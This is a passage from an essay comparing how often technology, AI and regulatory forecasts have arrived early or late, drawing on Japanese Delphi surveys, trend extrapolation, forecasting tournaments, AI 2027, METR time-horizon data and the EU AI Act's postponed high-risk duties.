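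The 30% rule also penalises dates that are too late, which a deadline does not. Suppose a forecaster in 1996 predicted that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as a success, but it fails the 30% rule because the date was 15 years off and the rule allows only about seven. The gap between 14% and 76% therefore does not measure how much better military forecasters are.

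Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. This is the best evidence against the view that forecast dates are usually too early, because the researchers collected forecasts in bulk rather than picking famous ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project behind the study, which the US Department of Defense commissioned. In the project's extended version, analysts went through 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence.

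The final check covered only about half of the assessable forecasts. The missing half could contain more failures, because events that happened usually leave press releases and products behind, while those that didn't may leave nothing. Forecasts that are too early as often as they are too late can also be too early on average, because some technologies arrive much later than predicted.

Fye and colleagues found that surveys and panels of experts produced the most forecasts of events that did happen, while quantitative methods came closest to the right date. Experts seem better at predicting what will happen than when. These findings don't show whether the experts' dates were too early or too late.

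Whether a forecast was too early can also depend on how a judge reads it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives a prediction from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet reached thousands, millions and billions of people in different decades, so the forecast looks accurate if "wide access" is read loosely but decades too early if it is read strictly. Muehlhauser paid the researchers behind the earlier project to study long-range forecasts, and he found those results hard to learn from too, partly because of this kind of ambiguity. He was also unconvinced by the random guesses the researchers used as a comparison, so it remains unclear how difficult the predictions were.

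TechCast's record suggests that its forecasts tended to be early. At a ten-year horizon, its average errors were +3 and −1 years. If the plus sign means that the event came after the forecast date, which is the natural reading, forecasts that were too early missed by an average of three years, and those that were too late missed by one. If equal numbers of forecasts fell on each side, the overall average would be one year too early, but without those numbers this is only a guess at the size of the bias. The test was also less rigorous than it looks, because the assessors apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption.

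### Expert surveys

The Japanese surveys offer a longer record. They use the Delphi method, in which a group of experts answers the same questionnaire at least twice and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Each survey covers about the next thirty years, and the forecast date published for each topic is the median of the experts' answers. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how far the topics in the first five surveys had been realized about twenty years after the experts answered.

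| Survey | Year of the check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

According to Yokoo, the expected dates were normally 15 to 20 years after a survey, so by the time of these checks many had passed. If only full realisation counts, 10 to 28% of topics had been realised, and the dates look much too early. If partial realisation also counts, the share rises to 64 to 84%, and there is little sign of a consistent error in either direction.

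The partial grade was sometimes generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that the judges thought had arrived more than five years ahead of their forecast dates, all with only the partial grade. They include an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion, expected in 2017, and measures to balance the earth's heat budget, expected in 2016. It is unclear what had to happen by 2009 for the second to count as partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that later surveys contained more topics about how a technology spreads through society, which are hard to judge and are often graded as partly realised. The falling share of full realisations therefore need not mean that experts got worse at predicting dates.

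A later check had a similar result. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, plus topics from the fifth that had not been realized by the previous check. About 70% had been at least partly realized.

Neither check gives the share of topics that arrived late. Yokoo explains that the 2009 assessment did not compare expected and actual years because it was often hard to say in which year a topic had come true. She does report that when experts checked each survey twenty years later, 20 to 30% of the topics with dates still in the future had already come true, wholly or partly. This alone isn't evidence that the dates were generally too late, since even a correct median date is too late about half the time.

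The direction of error differed by field. In the fifth survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to arrive after 2010, but 29 had at least partly arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where experts also expected many topics to take a long time, only one or two arrived early. In the sixth survey, experts forecast that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire, so the forecast was 18 years too late. Yokoo partly blames the method, because a median hides the forecasts of the few people who expect a breakthrough.

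Yet life science also had one of the clearest cases of forecasts that were too early. In 1977 the experts expected techniques to stop cancer from spreading within the body by 1993. In the surveys of 1982, 1987 and 1992, they answered the question under two headings and gave two dates each time: 1999 and 2003, then 2002 and 2005, then 2007 and 2011. Over 15 years the expected date moved 14 to 18 years later, so the goal remained about as far away as before. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, the experts expected a suitable drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032.

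Some topics may never arrive. The share of fully realised topics grew over time, but Yokoo reports that about 30% remained unrealised, and she suggests that these were either impossible within a few decades or had become obsolete. In the fourth and fifth surveys, rival technologies caused about three in ten failures. One topic, a worldwide digital telephone network of a type called ISDN, was due in 2004 but lost out to an alternative. Its forecasters had picked a technology that turned out not to be needed, so their error can't be measured in years.

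Two smaller pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. They judged the predictions over-optimistic, and many had become disillusioned with the exercise. Because the review came only a few years later, it could expose dates that were too early but not long-range dates that were too late. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* describes an official Japanese forecast that was far too cautious, since the country's mobile phone market grew to more than five times the predicted level. This was an error about size, but it implies that any date the government had set for reaching a market that large would have been too late.

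### Extrapolating a trend

If forecast dates are early because people imagine how a project will go or hope for a breakthrough, forecasts that extend a measured trend should lean less toward early dates, since they require neither. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested trend forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the result with what happened.

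Their method assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, changes each year by a steady amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The forecaster estimates $\mu$ from past data and extends the line. After $\tau$ years, the error is the sum of all the shocks since the forecast, plus $\tau$ times any error in the estimate of $\mu$. Both parts are as likely to be positive as negative, so under this model errors should grow with the horizon but not favor either direction. Farmer and Lafond derived the expected spread of errors at each horizon and found that it matched the hindcasts well. The match would have been poor if the hindcasts had a strong tendency to predict progress too early.

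These are errors in cost, and their meaning in years depends on how fast the cost is falling. If the actual cost is $r$ times the forecast and costs fall by a fraction $d$ each year, the forecast date for reaching that cost was too early by

$$\frac{\ln r}{-\ln(1-d)} \text{ years}.$$

Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper per year since 1980. If they cost 20% more than forecast on the expected date, they will reach the forecast cost 1.7 years late. For a technology that becomes only 3% cheaper per year, the same 20% error means a delay of six years. So it is easier to predict when a fast-improving technology will reach a given cost, even if forecasts of its cost are no more accurate.

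Experts forecasting nuclear power costs in the United States did much worse. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that for several decades these forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three. Nuclear electricity generally became more expensive over the period, so if a forecaster expected it to become cheap by a certain year, there may be no actual date to compare with the forecast. Someone extrapolating from past prices would at least have had a reason to doubt that they would fall.

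Trend forecasts, however, need a record of costs, which usually exists only for technologies that have been in production for years. No such record would exist for airships, human hibernation or the first machine of a new kind. Even a correct forecast of a product's price doesn't show whether people will buy it.

### Cultured meat

Cultured meat is grown from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. The companies developing it have published many dates for when it would reach shops and restaurants, and most of the dates that have passed were too early. Progress has continued, but more slowly than the companies predicted.

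This is good evidence about companies' dates but much weaker evidence about forecasters in general. The companies had investors to attract, and people who thought the technology was impossible, or too uncertain to put a date on, mostly published nothing. The failures also aren't independent. If growing cells in bulk proves harder than everyone thought, a hundred forecasts can fail for that one reason, so those hundred misses are evidence about only one slow technology. The same caution applies to the four Japanese dates for stopping the spread of cancer.

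### How large the lean is

For technologies that did arrive, forecasts had only a small tendency to be early. Fye and colleagues found no such tendency when they compared the number of early and late forecasts, and TechCast's errors suggest forecasts were early by perhaps one year in ten. That is about half the 20% overrun typical of larger software projects, and far too small to explain the failures that made technology forecasting notorious.

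The bias toward early dates looks larger when a grader includes events that have not happened. Suppose the dates of 100 forecasts have all passed. 30 of the events never happen, roughly the share of Japanese topics that remained unrealised, and the dates for the other 70 are split evenly between too early and too late, as in the study by Fye and colleagues. A researcher who counts only the events that happened finds 35 dates too early and 35 too late, and so no bias. A researcher who counts all 100 finds that 65 events had not happened by the forecast date, because 35 came later and 30 never came. The 30% and the even split come from different collections of forecasts, so 65% is an illustration, not an estimate. But the example explains how two researchers with similar records can reach different conclusions. The second researcher is right that the forecasts were too optimistic, but a later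 date would not have corrected the 30 forecasts of events that never happen.

Kahn and Wiener's list and the cultured-meat dates show the largest errors on the early side. In both cases the forecasters were enthusiastic about the subject or had a stake in it. In Japan too, few energy and transport topics were realised, and cost was a common obstacle in both fields.

Computing is the main exception. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data. Albright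 suggested that by 1967 the falling cost and rising power of computers already followed a steady trend that forecasters could extend. None of the three studies separates early from late errors within computing, but the higher accuracy means that a smaller share of forecasts could have been too early there than in any other large field.

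## The view that AI forecasts have mostly been too late

Many people who follow AI closely complain that forecasts about it have mostly been too late. In their experience, forecasters say that something AI systems can't yet do is decades away, and then a new model does it within a few years. If this is right, the slight tendency of forecasts in other fields to be early doesn't carry over to AI, and adding a few years to every AI date to correct for optimism makes the forecasts worse.

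The complaint is about recent forecasts, because the first AI forecasts were far too early. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years later than predicted. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation programme in 1982, hoping for computers that could reason and converse within about a decade, but ended it without building them.

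### Growth, anchors and overlooked routes

Forecast dates can be too late because people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish grows from one hour to two in six months. A forecaster who expects another hour every six months will put 16-hour tasks seven years away. If the length keeps doubling every six months, the system will reach them in eighteen months. Experienced forecasters rarely extend a straight line like this, but they can still use an outdated growth rate.

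AI forecasters may also start from today's best system and adjust upwards too little, just as planners can add too little time for delays. This error makes the planners' dates too early but the AI forecasters' dates too late.

A third explanation is that people overlook some of the ways a technology could succeed. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that a technology needs only one workable route, but pessimists assume it must work in one particular way, find a weak step and conclude that it will fail. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making material for an atomic bomb at once, because each faced formidable obstacles and only one had to work.

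Suppose a goal has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of succeeding within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

A forecaster who has thought of only one route will say 10%. Overlooking the other routes affects dates even more. If each route's chance of success stays the same from year to year, counting five routes instead of one cuts the median arrival time from about 33 years to under seven.

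This is the reverse of the driverless taxi service, which needed all five of its parts. Many technologies have several possible routes, each of which needs several parts. If a second, independent way of building the taxi service also needed five parts, each with an 80% chance of being ready, the chance that at least one version opens would be 55%, up from 33% with a single version. Routes also tend to fail together, just as parts do. If all five routes in the example above depended on the same cheap chip, the chance of success could be little more than 10%.

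The argument fits some AI forecasts better than others. A correct proof or a high test score has many possible routes, because any method that produces it will do. A product that has to satisfy customers, regulators and insurers is more like the taxi service. Forecasts of what AI can do are therefore likely to be too late more often than forecasts of when people will use it.

### The 2022 tournament

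In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were experts in these fields and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The tournament had 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 whose answers became known. Four of those 38 were about results that AI systems later achieved.

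| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

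If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' estimates would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' estimates about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they always occurred together, the superforecasters' implied chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%. The result is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. It may also exaggerate the pattern of late forecasts, because some questions can be settled early only if progress is fast.

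The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. General caution or optimism can't explain errors in both directions. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

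Staying close to the present was also a good strategy on most questions. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. A forecaster who took the AI results as a reason to expect rapid change everywhere would have done badly in the rest of the tournament.

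### A survey of optimists

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse the answers. AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Their forecasts therefore test whether even people who expect fast progress predict it too late.

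The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a new record. The last column shows the actual improvement divided by the improvement the median forecaster predicted.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
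| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench. Some forecasters seem to have judged the test by how hard it looked instead of extrapolating from its past scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because forecasters knew that companies trained their models to do well on it. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well overall as people who expected them later.

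The forecasters were much further off about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income projected over a year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from its actual level of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, it passed $16 billion around the start of August, so the forecast was about five months too late.

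This is partly because AI Digest had given the forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI takes over programmers' work early in 2027, and AI systems far more capable than people appear by the end of that year. The scenario included dated figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, so the group could check it before 2027.

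They estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, instead of marking each figure right or wrong. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, reached $500 billion in October, after about six months. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about one third.

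If an event comes $T$ months into the scenario and the real pace is $m$, it should arrive after

$$\frac{T}{m} \text{ months}.$$

AI 2027, the most famous forecast of rapid AI progress, was too early, judging by the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, what the scenario predicts for January 2027, 21 months after it begins, would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and happen in December 2027. Its predictions for the end of 2027 would move to the middle of 2029. Everything would take 54% longer than predicted, which is a larger overrun than the median for big software projects and a little smaller than that of the students' theses.

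But the 65% is an average of widely differing results. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were expected to reach 85% by the middle of 2025 but reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against the authors' model, or 0.66 times when measured against a graph they had published with an error in it. The authors got 65% by averaging by category, because seven of their fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

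Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The two forecasters had new measurements of coding ability, and Kokotajlo was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By August they thought events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

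The biggest change came in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had investigated Anthropic's research and estimated that it was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

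The authors now expect an AI system that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Other forecasters were surprised too. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't fully evaluate this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be read in several ways. The predicted event also hasn't happened, so a new forecast date doesn't yet show that the old one was wrong.

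Forecasters whose dates are consistently too late should have to move them earlier repeatedly. These authors moved theirs later for most of a year and then earlier for most of the next. AI 2027 would have seemed too early to someone grading it in February 2026, but too late to someone who looked only at the acceleration of research in November.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has made expert opinion on AI easier to test. Its members, who work in industry, universities and policy, answer new questions every month. In the second round, in 2025, the institute asked members for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

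*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance by 2040. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. If the chance per year is constant between those dates, the cumulative chance reaches 50% around 2037. Opinions varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

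AI reached the milestone in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was valid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes both results.

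The implied median was therefore about eleven years too late. The experts did allow for the possibility by giving it a 20% chance, but that chance covered more than five years. If they spread it evenly, they gave only about 5% to the period that ended in November 2026. The question also had a low threshold, since substantial help would have been enough, and Claude did much more than help. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude made technical advances beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, so a forecast of the award itself would have a later arrival date.

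Specialists were surprised too. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

Forecasters can also easily miss a second route to the same result. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds, even a forecaster who dismissed AI entirely could have predicted a proof far too late.

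### Forecasts of how long a task AI can do

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete with a given rate of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person who is new to the project. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often.

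METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that by early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. A time horizon of 5 hours would take 21 months to reach 40 hours at the old rate and 11 months at the new one.

LEAP's members apparently forecast growth close to the old rate. When they answered in April and May 2026, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the faster rate, the forecast for December would have been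 about 7.5 hours.

The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon doubled at the same rate, it passed eight hours around October 2026, and all three dates were more than a year too late. This is an extrapolation, because the 3.6-month figure is for tasks that models complete half the time.

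In January 2026, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance to a figure between 15 and 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

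Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models had reached 27 hours by 20 November. At the current rate they would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, so the January forecast was close and the correction went too far. The comparison isn't exact, because METR now uses new, harder tasks and companies have stronger unreleased models. But it illustrates the risk of revising a forecast sharply after one surprising result. The measurement that alarmed Cotra had a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

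Small tests can also exaggerate a surprise. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks of the survey closing. But the test had only 15 such problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

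The panel's most important date is still far off. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If they do agree, the median year is 2050. Counting the 20% chance that they don't, the implied median is closer to 2057. AI 2027 argues that AI better than top experts at virtually all non-physical work could well arrive before 2028. The two forecasts are almost thirty years apart, so they can't both be nearly right, whatever either group's past record.

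### What AI can do and how much people use it

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks AI is becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects driverless cars to take over most ride-hailing eventually, but only city by city, as they deal with each new set of regulations. On this view, we would expect forecasts of AI capabilities to be too late and forecasts of everyday use to be too early, as they often were for older technologies that took decades to spread.

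Some of the evidence fits. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, even though those tools scored well on programming tests. The AI Digest forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. This measures concern, not use, but people who expected AI to become prominent in ordinary life expected it too soon.

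Work inside AI companies provides a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its AI agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On METR's tests, the best public models succeed about half the time at 27-hour tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas a researcher's work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts like AI 2027 greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

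Practical ability may be growing quickly even though the gap in level is large. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could do with 35% success therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's old estimate for test tasks. The length they could do with 80% success, which Naam looks at, grew much more slowly. On the same data, a forecaster could be too early about reliable AI workers and too late about AI workers that need supervision.

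Revenue is the main counterexample to the idea that use lags behind forecasts, since customers pay for AI because they expect to use it. The AI Digest forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI but still underestimated revenue by almost half. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its early dates, was more optimistic still, with $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by 2026. Zvi notes in *AI #190* that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion at an annual rate, so the scenario's revenue forecast was also too late.

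But revenue can grow quickly without AI spreading to most people, because a few heavy users can spend a great deal. At OpenAI in October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. This was internal use, not sales, but a customer who uses that much brings in as much revenue as thousands of ordinary subscribers. Forecasts of the share of people who use AI, or of working hours that involve it, are a better test of everyday use, and most of them are not yet due. LEAP's median expert, for example, expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030.

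The record so far fits a division between software and physical technology at least as well as one between capability and use. Forecasts were too late for test scores, proofs and sales of AI services, which can all increase without anyone building a new kind of machine for each customer. They were too early for hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress requires factories and equipment. Kott and Perconti's judges similarly found military forecasts more accurate for information technologies than for weapons and vehicles. If this division holds, driverless cars and household robots are more likely than AI programmers to arrive later than forecast, even if they use the same models.

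## Why predictions about laws and regulation miss their dates

When a law takes effect depends on politicians, officials and judges, who can block it, speed it up or change its date. The difference between software and hardware helps little in predicting that date, because a law doesn't require a new kind of machine.

### Long chains and single signatures

To become law, a US bill normally has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate and then get the president's signature. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance in the House this year, a 40% chance in the Senate once the House has passed it, and a 95% chance of a signature after that. The chance of enactment is

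$$0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.23.$$

A successful House vote makes the news and may make the law look close, but it raises the chance only to 38%.

The arithmetic is the same as for the driverless taxi service, except that these steps usually happen in order, so a committee that takes three months too long delays every later step. A bill also lapses if it hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and its sponsors have to start again in the next one. Missing that deadline by a week can therefore delay the law by a year or more.

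Other government actions need only one decision. A president can sign an executive order on any day of the year, and public anger about a new abuse can push legislators to agree on a ban within months. A deadline written into law also differs from an engineer's forecast because the people who set it can usually move it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the duties.

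| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force, with high-risk duties due from 2 August 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| 7 May 2026 | Council and Parliament agree on new dates |
| 27 July 2026 | Postponement enters into force |
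| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into products such as toys and lifts |

Lawmakers postponed the date for stand-alone systems by 16 months, six days before the original date. They explained in the regulation that the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all behind schedule. Companies would have had to comply before the standards and guidance were finished. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, called the delay inevitable because the 2026 date was practically impossible to meet. The original timetable depended on several separate bodies all finishing on time, and the same error is behind many predicted dates for machines.

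Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that under the Commission's proposal the duties could have started earlier if the standards were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest start dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead because they hoped these would be clearer for companies. The duties therefore have scheduled start dates again, though another amendment could change them.

When the Council announced the deal in December 2023, it said the Act should apply from 2026. That was right for much of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists rules that stayed on schedule, including those for general-purpose models and deepfake labelling. For the high-risk duties, the forecast was at least 16 months too early.

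A forecast of the delay itself was also slightly too early. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that early implementation of the Act would be "softer than anticipated" because lawmakers would worry that they had gone too far. A year later it graded the prediction partially correct because the Commission was phasing in obligations and relying on a voluntary code first. The Commission proposed the postponement, which is much stronger evidence of softening, only weeks later.

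During negotiations over the regulation that delayed the high-risk duties, legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the rest of the package. If the new date holds, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application. A forecaster who assumed the usual pace of EU legislation would have predicted a date for the ban that was years too late.

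### Overriding US state AI laws

Many technology companies want a single national rulebook to replace the different AI laws in each state. The first attempt came in Congress, where the House passed a budget bill on 22 May 2025 with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (McDermott, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later. Later that year Congress left a similar provision out of a second bill (Mondaq, *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*).

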